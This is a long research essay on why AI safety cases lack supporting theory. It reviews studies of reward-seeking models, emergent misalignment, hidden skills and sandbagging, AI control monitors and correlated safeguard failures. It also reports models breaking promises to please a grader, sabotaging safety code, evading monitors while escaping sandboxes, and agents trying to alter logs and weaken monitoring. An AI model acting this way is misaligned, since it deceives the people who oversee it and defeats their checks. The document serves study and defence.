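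Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the motives by changing what a model believes about its grader. They generated thousands of fake articles, memos and other documents describing a world in which the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. They then compared how the copies behaved:

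gap = rate of the behaviour when the grader wants it − rate when the leadership wants it

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. In early trials, models that learned what one authority wanted tended to infer that the others wanted it too, so a model that followed the grader might have been trying to please its users. The documents therefore have to describe the grader and someone else as wanting different things.

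Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in a training run that targeted capability and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards completing the task, and 9 per cent of the time when they described one that rewards honesty, a gap of 78 percentage points. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, a gap of 16 points. Each figure comes from about 300 trials, so chance cannot explain the difference. A second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

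The researchers had first checked the method on copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly showed the user-pleasing copy slightly favouring the grader, which the researchers attributed to weak training of that copy. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on programming tests. On a harmless matter of coding style, its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. In another open model, Kimi K2.5, the same kind of training raised the gap only from 2 to 15.

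These results do not show that released models are reward-seekers, because the o3 versions lacked the safety training that released models receive, and most of the tests involved programming. But safety training may not prevent reward-seeking, since a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants will score well in that training too. A tester who saw only the late version that believed its grader rewarded honesty would have seen it keep its promise 91 times in 100, and could not have told from this how much its honesty depended on that belief.

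Bad behaviour in a test can have several explanations. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) proposes that models sometimes misbehave because they are trying to do what researchers seem to expect. In a small open model, strengthening internal features linked to pleasing people raised the model's awareness of tests about as much as strengthening features linked to scheming.

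Training can also produce a disposition that nobody rewarded. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security holes and did not mention them. When they then asked the model eight selected questions unrelated to code, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, including some that recommended that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment. It almost disappeared when they kept the insecure answers but changed the requests to say that the code was for a security class. The model had learned to write the same code in both cases, so the code alone cannot have caused the wider change. They also trained a version that gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained a certain phrase and almost never otherwise. A tester who did not know the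 phrase would have missed the misalignment.

Turner and colleagues soon produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice. It appeared in up to 40 per cent of answers, and they found it even in a model with only half a billion parameters. A team at OpenAI traced the effect partly to an internal feature associated with villainous characters, and reversed it by training the model on a few hundred good examples. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic then found the effect under more realistic conditions. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks and trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own reinforcement learning where cheating was possible. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project in 12 per cent of trials. After ordinary safety training, it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved as an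 agent.

When MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that cheating was acceptable there, it cheated as much as before, but most of the wider misalignment disappeared. Encouragingly, this gives researchers the beginnings of an explanation, in which the model learns what sort of character would act that way. But they found the effect by experiment and explained it afterwards. To infer a motive from a training record, a developer would have to know in advance which details matter, and before 2025 few people would have listed the stated reason for wanting insecure code.

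### From failed elicitation to inability

An inability argument concludes from the testers' failure that other people would fail too. This follows only if there is a limit on how much a better method could raise the score. The history of language models gives little reason to assume that this limit is low.

In 2022 Kojima and colleagues tested a version of GPT-3 that was already in public use. It correctly answered 17.7 per cent of a set of arithmetic word problems, and 78.7 per cent when they added the words "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Anyone who had taken the lower score as the model's limit would have underestimated it by a factor of more than four, and the better method took almost no effort.

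A similar gain occurred in hacking, where it matters more. In 2024 Meta published a test that included buffer overflows, flaws in which a program writes past the memory set aside for it. The best score on those problems was 0.05 out of 1. Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, then gave language models a debugger, a code browser, room to reason at length and several attempts, and the best score rose to 1.00. Some of the gain came from the extra attempts, which an attacker could also make.

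Even the measurement of evaluation awareness has this problem. Earlier researchers chose five questions that worked well on GPT-4.1 and used them on every model. Li and colleagues instead searched for the best questions for each model and found the fixed set missed up to 0.08 of the score. Some prompts that worked well on one model did little better than chance on another. They concluded that a tester cannot know beforehand which models' scores a fixed set will underestimate.

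Developers' best substitute for a law is extra training on worked solutions, which the cyber template also relies on. In 2024 Greenblatt and colleagues tested this method on models they had trained to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good solutions often recovered the skill without the password, but poor solutions worked less reliably. Testers would face this problem if a model were secretly more skilled than the people writing the solutions, which is becoming a realistic concern in subjects such as mathematics and hacking.

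A safety case has to cover the methods attackers may gain later as well as those they have at release. A developer could point out that few attackers are as skilled as a professional testing team, but an unskilled attacker can copy methods that others publish. A model may stay in use for a year or more, and in that time many more people will work on it than the developer ever employed. If the developer has released the weights, nobody can withdraw the model when a better method appears.

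### From one model to its successor

Anthropic's 2025 conclusion about sabotage by future models assumed that similar models behave similarly. A law that justified this assumption would have to limit how much a given change in training can alter a model's behaviour.

For common faults, the assumption of similarity works moderately well. Williams and colleagues measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT before and after OpenAI replaced GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. The rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 of them. Even so, their simulations predicted the new rates no better on average than a forecast that repeated the old ones, and did better on only 11 of the 20 kinds. A developer who can tolerate a rate several times higher than the last model's could reasonably rely on this similarity, at least for updates this small.

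Records of earlier models contain no rate for a fault that none of those models had. "Calculator hacking", a form of cheating to earn reward, first appeared in GPT-5.1. Larger changes in training can also change behaviour much more. Højmark and colleagues measured a gap between promise-breaking rates that grew from 16 to 78 percentage points within a single training run, so the model's design stayed the same. Some changes are improvements, such as Claude models leaving a weak sandbox less often, but the earlier model's record did not predict those either.

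Developers often rely on monitors that read a model's written reasoning. These monitors work best if the model has to write its reasoning down to solve hard problems. AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write any working. According to 凤凰网科技, the hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take a strong competition student about 6 minutes. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the figure was about 40 minutes. A safety case that assumed models could do little without visible reasoning might have been sound for one model and unsound for the next. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. They follow these properties closely, so a developer who paid less attention would probably not have forecast the change.

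### From several safeguards to a joint failure rate

Suppose a developer protects a system with a model that refuses harmful requests, a monitor that checks its actions, and a sandbox. Each fails on 1 harmful attempt in 100. If they fail independently, all three fail together on 1 attempt in a million.

Now suppose that 2 per cent of attempts are ingenious enough to defeat each safeguard half the time, and that the rest never succeed. Each safeguard still fails on 1 attempt in 100. But the chance that all of them fail together is

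0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025

or 1 in 400, which is 2,500 times as often as before. Each safeguard has the same failure rate in both cases, so testing them separately could never reveal the difference.

Separately written programs for the same task also tend to fail together. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 of them on a million test cases in the 1980s, at least two failed on the same case 1,255 times, far more than independence would predict. Nuclear engineers allow for this by assuming that some fraction of a component's failures, often up to a tenth, will also affect its backup. They base that fraction on decades of equipment records, but AI developers have no comparable records for their safeguards.

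There are good reasons to expect AI safeguards to fail together. AISI notes that developers typically use one frontier model to monitor another, and such models are trained on much the same text. A capable model may also interfere with its safeguards. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents have tried to alter their own activity logs and to weaken monitoring inside the company. These attempts were visible in the agents' written reasoning, and METR found no evidence that the agents had successfully tampered with that reasoning. If an attempt to weaken monitoring succeeded, the monitor would fail just when the model was misbehaving.

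Developers also know the individual failure rates less well than the calculation requires. There are few real examples of harmful actions by AI agents, so testers invent some and count how many the monitor misses. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that the same monitor missed between 0.2 and 23 per cent of successful attacks, depending on how the testers had generated them. If two independent monitors each had the same miss rate in this range, both would miss between 4 in a million and 1 in 19 attacks.

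A developer can avoid assuming independence by testing the safeguards together. AISI did this when it told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 per cent of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused, which were 64 per cent of Mythos 5.2's total, and the version tested had its own safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required complicated actions. A developer can directly measure a joint failure rate of 45 per cent, or even one in 1,000. The missing law matters when the claim is about one failure in a million or fewer, because few developers can run enough realistic attacks to check that claim, so they have to multiply the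 safeguards' separate failure rates instead.

### Claims that need none of these laws

Some claims are narrow enough to need none of the five inferences. Suppose a company uses a language model to sort customer letters into five folders, and an ordinary program rejects any output except a folder name. The system cannot explain how to make a nerve agent, whatever goals the model has and however well it can recognise a test. The company can establish this by reading the program. It still has to measure how often the system misfiles letters, but a few thousand examples are enough for that.

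An inability argument is also safe for a sufficiently weak model. GPT-2, released in 2019, struggled to keep a page of text coherent. Better prompts can multiply a model's score several times, but they will not make GPT-2 a competent chemist. People have also had its weights for years and have tested it extensively. The conclusion still rests on a regularity, but the margin is so wide that nobody needs to know exactly how much elicitation could add. The margin shrinks as models improve, and it has largely disappeared for frontier models in subjects such as hacking.

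A developer can tolerate being wrong when failures are small, visible and reversible. Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would engage in calculator hacking 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. An error that large would be disastrous in a safety case about weapons. In this case, the developer could count the failures after release and work on a correction, and users suffered little in the meantime. But all three conditions have to hold, and the harm from bad medical advice may be neither visible nor reversible.

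A company could write a sound safety case for many harmless tasks of this kind, but a case for releasing a frontier model for general use has to cover the model's other uses as well.

### Don't people trust each other without a theory?

People let surgeons operate on them and leave children with babysitters without a theory of how brains produce behaviour, so it may seem unfair to require a comparable theory for AI. The comparison has some merit, because employers make several of the same inferences as AI safety cases. They judge motives from past behaviour, and they know that people behave better when watched.

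Employers, though, start with more knowledge than they could write down, because everyone has a similar kind of brain and a lifetime's experience of how other people turn out. This gives them a rough but well-tested guide to what a person will do in a new situation. Some of this knowledge may carry over to language models, because they learned from human writing. Emergent misalignment even makes some sense in human terms, since someone who secretly plants security holes is probably not a nice person. But relying on the resemblance would be risky, because Mythos 5 could explain clearly why an action would hurt someone and still did it in the simulated attacks, more readily than most people with that understanding would.

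Trust in people also fails more often than the comparison suggests. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two lie-detector tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow. In 2015 a co-pilot whom Germanwings had judged fit to fly locked the captain out of the cockpit and crashed the aircraft, killing all 150 people on board. When one person could do enormous harm, institutions try not to depend on that person's motives. The US Air Force requires two officers to launch a nuclear missile, and after the Germanwings crash many airlines required two people in the cockpit at all times.

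These precautions work because people differ. Suppose one employee in 1,000 is a thief. A company with 10,000 employees will have about ten thieves, and thousands of honest colleagues who might catch them. Now suppose the company replaces its staff with 10,000 copies of one model, and one model in 1,000 is disposed to steal. The average number of thieves is still ten, but usually there are none, and one time in 1,000 all 10,000 copies are thieves, including the ones that check the accounts. Requiring two employees to approve each payment protects the company against a dishonest person, but it does little if both approvals come from copies of the same model.

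## What could close the gaps, and what should developers do until then?

Researchers are trying either to find the missing laws or to build systems whose safety does not depend on them. None of this work yet covers a whole frontier model, but it has made more progress on some of the five inferences than on others.

### Explaining a network from its weights

If developers could determine a model's motives and abilities from its weights, they would not have to infer them from tests. It would then matter less that a model can recognise a test, or that testers might have missed an ability. But the next model would have different weights and would need its own explanation.

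*AlgZoo*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC counts a network as explained only if somebody can calculate its accuracy from its weights, without running it on a sample of inputs.

One of these networks has ten parameters and receives two numbers, x₀ and x₁. It chooses its answer by the sign of

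a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive and depend on which of six regions the two numbers fall in. The second-largest of two numbers is simply the smaller one, so the sign ought to change exactly where x₀ equals x₁. That happens if a₀ and a₁ are equal there, and in the trained network they differ by about one part in 2,048. The network therefore goes wrong only on a thin sliver of inputs, about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the error rate ARC measured. Finding that rate by sampling would take tens of thousands of trials.

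ARC thinks it more or less understands a network of 32 parameters. The next one it studied closely has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. Five of its 16 neurons track the largest number so far, some of them leaving out a recent number. ARC used the same idea to build a network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time. But most of the other eleven neurons have too many connections to interpret this way, and ARC still cannot calculate the trained network's accuracy well. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match the precision of ordinary sampling with the same computing power, and a model with a trillion parameters is more than two billion times as large as this network.

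Researchers might be able to calculate the rate of a model's failures from its weights, without running it. This would be useful for failures too rare for tests to measure. It would add little for a figure like 95.3 per cent accuracy, which anyone can measure by sampling.

A critic could fairly say that ARC asks for too much. A lift engineer does not account for every atom in her cable, and a safety case might need only a reliable internal sign that a model has classified its input as a likely test. The most encouraging recent work on a large model is an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of networks. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises the audit, in which about 90 per cent of the neurons seemed to have one main function and only 2 to 4 per cent looked like arbitrary mixtures. This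 matters because many researchers had thought that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, which would make single neurons poor units of explanation.

If that holds up, interpreting large models may be much easier than people assumed, though Africa calls the most optimistic version highly speculative. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million such neurons, so 2 to 4 per cent would still be about 33,000 to 66,000, and a rare dangerous behaviour could depend on any of them. Knowing what each neuron does is also only a start. ARC knew what five of its network's 16 neurons did but could not use that knowledge to estimate accurately how often the network fails.

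### A mathematics of training

Another approach is to predict what training will produce. A theory that did so would help developers infer a model's motive from its training and forecast how its successor will behave. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, made such prediction its first priority in 2026. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* explains that tests of today's models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". Learning mechanics mostly predicts averages such as the loss, so theorists still need a theory that predicts behaviour.

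On 3 December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a framework called trait selection decomposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes it as a way to measure the pressures in reinforcement learning that make a trait, such as flattery or deception, more or less common. The aim is to replace the verbal arguments researchers now make about these pressures with quantities they can compare and test.

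Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, had derived a compact equation for the same problem a month earlier. Each step of training multiplies the probability of every possible output by some factor. If the trait of a given output is fixed, then

change in average trait = average of (factor × trait) − (average factor × average trait)

The right-hand side is the covariance of the factor and the trait. It is positive when the outputs that training makes more likely tend to have the trait. Suppose 40 per cent of a model's answers follow a hint from the user, and one step of training multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.15 and of all the others by 0.9. The average factor is 1 and the average of factor times trait is 0.4 × 1.15 = 0.46, so the share of answers that follow the hint rises by 0.06. The biologist George Price published the same equation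 in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes a population.

The trait can spread even if nobody rewards it. Soubki and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with an answer suggested by another person, and the reward depended only on whether the model answered correctly. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. The equation's estimates stayed close to the measured rise.

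This account clearly explains how a bad habit can spread along with a good one, but it can't yet be used to predict when that will happen. The equation follows from the definition of the factors, and Soubki and colleagues computed those factors from the model after each update. To predict which traits a training run will spread, a developer has to know in advance which outputs it will favour.

The framework of van der Weij and colleagues predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training should favour strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL*, an earlier essay with a toy model of the same effect, helps explain why. Suppose training consists of 100,000 practice attempts. If they cover 10 kinds of task, the model gets 10,000 attempts to learn the tricks specific to each. If they cover 1,000 kinds, it gets only 100. But working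 out what the grader will reward may be much the same skill in every task, in which case the model practises it 100,000 times either way. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still win if the training is varied enough.

The prediction is unwelcome because developers vary their training to get general-purpose models, but experiments could refute it. The toy model is certainly too simple. It assumes that every output is either reward-seeking or not, and that ordinary improvement at a task does not make reward-seeking more effective. *Physics of RL* calls it hopeless to test such assumptions directly on existing training runs, and recommends small experiments in which researchers can measure each quantity separately.

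A theory of this kind would have to explain how reinforcement learning changes a model's behavior, and when. Højmark and colleagues had found that o3 sided more with its grader as reinforcement learning went on. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. This was a course project on one model, so it is modest evidence, and Olmo's training may have differed from o3's in some way that matters. With a mature theory, vigji could have calculated whether to expect the effect in Olmo.

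Even a perfect account of selection would not be enough to predict which of two equally rewarded habits a model learns. Højmark and colleagues mention a software agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Both habits had earned the same reward, so selection could not favor either. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* therefore includes both how well a pattern of thought is rewarded and how likely it was to begin with. For a frontier model, those starting probabilities come from the earlier training on text, and nobody can yet calculate them either.

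### Proofs about software

Mathematical proof gives the strongest guarantees of any method here, and AI has recently made it much less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, once took experts 20 person-years.

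These libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of machine-generated inputs to find crashes. The researchers automatically turned those tests into formal statements that no input of up to 64 megabytes makes the program fail, according to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Testing could never cover every input of that size, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof, and it found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

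Nobody has to read those 180 million lines or trust Claude's motives. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) explains that a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so a model that produces nonsense has to try again. This is unusually useful for a safety case, because the evidence is sound whatever one thinks of the system that produced it. People still have to check that the statement proved is the one they wanted. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the guarantees hold for 239 specified entry points to the libraries, and within a mathematical model of one type of processor and of Linux. They would not cover a fault in a real chip.

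Proving such things about a language model is harder. Suppose a program copies a message into a space of 100 characters, using a counter that its programmer meant never to pass 100. Somebody can prove that it never does, for every possible message, by checking that the counter starts below 100 and that no step takes it past 100. The proof works because the programmer had a rule in mind and wrote the code to follow it. Gradient descent doesn't provide such rules for a network, and the AlgZoo results suggest that they are hard to reconstruct.

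Also, no one has an exact statement of harmlessness to prove, whereas the designers of ACAS Xu had an exact statement of good advice. One could prove that the software that runs a language model never crashes, but the weights are just data to that software, so the proof would hold whether the model was harmless or dangerous.

Proof can strengthen a safety case that relies on several safeguards. If a developer proves that a sandbox has no memory errors, no model can escape by exploiting one, however capable or badly motivated, and the developer can leave that route out of the joint failure rate. But a model can still use a password that somebody left within reach, or try to persuade a person to help, as Mythos 5 did with its fake accounts.

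### Guarantees about oversight

A model that does research inside an AI company could sabotage the work by reporting false results, and its supervisors might not be able to tell. *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving, 2025) outlines a safety case for this situation. In a debate, two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a judge who could not have worked it out alone, and training rewards the winner.

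A simple case shows why debate might work. Suppose one debater claims that a calculation of a million steps gives a certain result, and the other disagrees. The first states the intermediate result at the halfway point. If the final result is wrong, at least one half must contain a mistake, and the opponent says which half it disputes. They split that half in the same way. After 20 rounds a single step remains, which the judge can check, so an honest debater wins whether it made the claim or disputed it.

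Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved in 2023 that, for a broad class of questions, an honest debater can win with a moderate amount of computing, even against an opponent who uses vastly more. One serious difficulty was that a dishonest debater might break a false claim into many plausible pieces, knowing that one was wrong and that its opponent could not find it. In 2025 they proved another theorem that deals with this, as long as the conclusion does not depend on tiny errors in the probabilities of the pieces.

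The theorems describe an ideal game in which the debaters play nearly as well as possible and the judge is reliable on the smallest steps. To apply them to an actual model, Buhl and colleagues need four claims: that the model has become good at debate, that a good debater is mostly honest, that the model stays honest in use, and that the company can tolerate some errors. Theory mainly supports the second claim, and even that one requires someone to measure how often human judges are wrong.

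Determining whether the model has become good at debate is a new form of the elicitation problem. A model could avoid becoming honest by not trying the strategies that training would reinforce. Buhl and colleagues' safety case therefore depends on guarantees about what the model explores in training, which need further research.

The proposal to keep training the model by debate while it is in use is more promising. If the company picks answers for debate at random, after the model has given them, the model cannot behave well only when it is being checked. The company then has little need to infer how the model will behave in use from separate tests, because the tests are a sample of that use.

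Tolerating some errors also helps. Suppose a model answers 10,000 research questions and lies on average in at most 1 in 1,000 of them, or ten in all. If it takes 100 lies to ruin the research, the chance that the model tells that many is at most 10/100, or 10 per cent, even if it lies in coordinated bursts. A lower rate of lying reduces this limit in proportion. But the calculation is useless if a single lie could ruin the research, and it doesn't address the risk that a user asks an honest model how to make a weapon.

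### Is a safety case worth writing before then?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in 2025 that companies would probably not manage to produce a high-assurance safety case for very powerful AI. Such a case would show, for example, that a company has less than a 0.25 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe over its lifetime. He put the chance of a company producing such a safety case at less than 20 per cent if, within four years, it built AI that outperformed the best human experts.

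His reasoning about scheming, in which a model hides its aims until it can act on them, is hard to answer. Even if all the evidence turned out well, he could imagine lowering his estimate of the chance of scheming only to about 3 per cent. The company would then need further evidence strong enough to cut the risk by another factor of about 12. He thought there was perhaps a 40 per cent chance that containing and monitoring the model could not cut the risk tenfold at a price a competitive company would pay. He also wanted the more responsible companies to keep going without such a safety case, because they could use their models to reduce the danger from other companies. In the meantime he preferred honest analysis of the risk, and tests that could produce clear evidence of danger.

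Following this advice would not oblige a company to act on its risk estimate. A company could announce a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe and release the model anyway, which would be candid but would make no one safer. The estimate would also depend heavily on the company's prior beliefs, so two careful companies could report very different figures from the same tests. A standard, by contrast, sometimes does change what a company does, as when OpenAI briefly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

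Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, objects to the comparison with other industries. Engineers understand the parts of an aircraft and have difficulty mainly in managing their complex arrangement, whereas a system built on a frontier model may be a fairly simple arrangement around one part that nobody understands. The dangers also come from adversaries, either people who attack the system or the model itself. Engineers have tried to adapt safety cases to deliberate attack, but Shlegeris considers that work experimental.

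He is right that the record of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power is weak evidence of how well they would work for AI. Critics answered that he was describing a lack of skill, which alignment research exists to overcome, and not a permanent feature of the subject. If nobody can yet write the kind of argument for AI that people expect for a single aircraft, the comparison at least shows how unusual the situation is. The basic form of claims, arguments and evidence also does not require the danger to be accidental. The debate-based sketch, for example, assumes that the model may try to deceive its supervisors.

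*Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (Hilton et al., 2025) argues that developers should write safety cases now. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading companies promised to define the level of risk they would find intolerable and explain how they would stay below it, and a safety case is a natural way to keep that promise. A rule requiring safety cases would also leave developers free to choose their methods, so it would not go out of date when the technology changes. The best reason to start early is probably that writing an argument down exposes its gaps. The cyber inability template, for example, marks its completeness claims as unsupported assumptions.

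But a bad safety case can be worse than none. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed the dangers that mattered and left about 40 per cent of the hazards it listed unresolved. Its writers had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They were relying on an empirical regularity, but the safety case made it look as if they had analysed the risks properly.

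A developer can take much of Greenblatt's advice and still write a safety case. It can publish the argument, mark each step that lacks support, estimate the chance that the step is wrong, and state which result would make it withdraw the model. The document might well fail to justify a release, and a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to make the argument look stronger than it is, which is a good reason to let outsiders with full access review it.

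Yudkowsky, Soares and others draw a simpler conclusion, that development should halt until developers can show their systems are safe. A nuclear operator that cannot show its reactor is safe may not run it while it looks for a better argument. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely. If the first serious failure could be irreversible, the builder should surely bear the burden of proof.

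The practical objection is that a halt protects people only if nearly every capable developer observes it. A company that stops alone mostly lets its competitors take the lead. There is also a scientific objection, since Simon and colleagues point out that theorists have learned the most from recent networks. But a ban on larger models would still leave plenty to study, since ARC has not finished studying even a model with 432 parameters.

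### What the rules require

No major jurisdiction yet requires a company to prove that a frontier model is safe before release, the way Britain does for nuclear reactors. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by simulated attack, to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice also asks them to explain in writing why they consider a model's remaining risks acceptable and when that explanation would no longer hold, which is in effect a safety case. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission can now examine models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

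In the United States, some state requirements are binding. California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers since January 2026 to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, with civil penalties if they do not. The federal commitments, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, are voluntary and carry no penalties comparable to the European ones. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may be hired before there are definite standards to audit against. They could still do useful work without a theory of deep learning. An auditor who checked the settings, for example, could have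 discovered that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were switched off.
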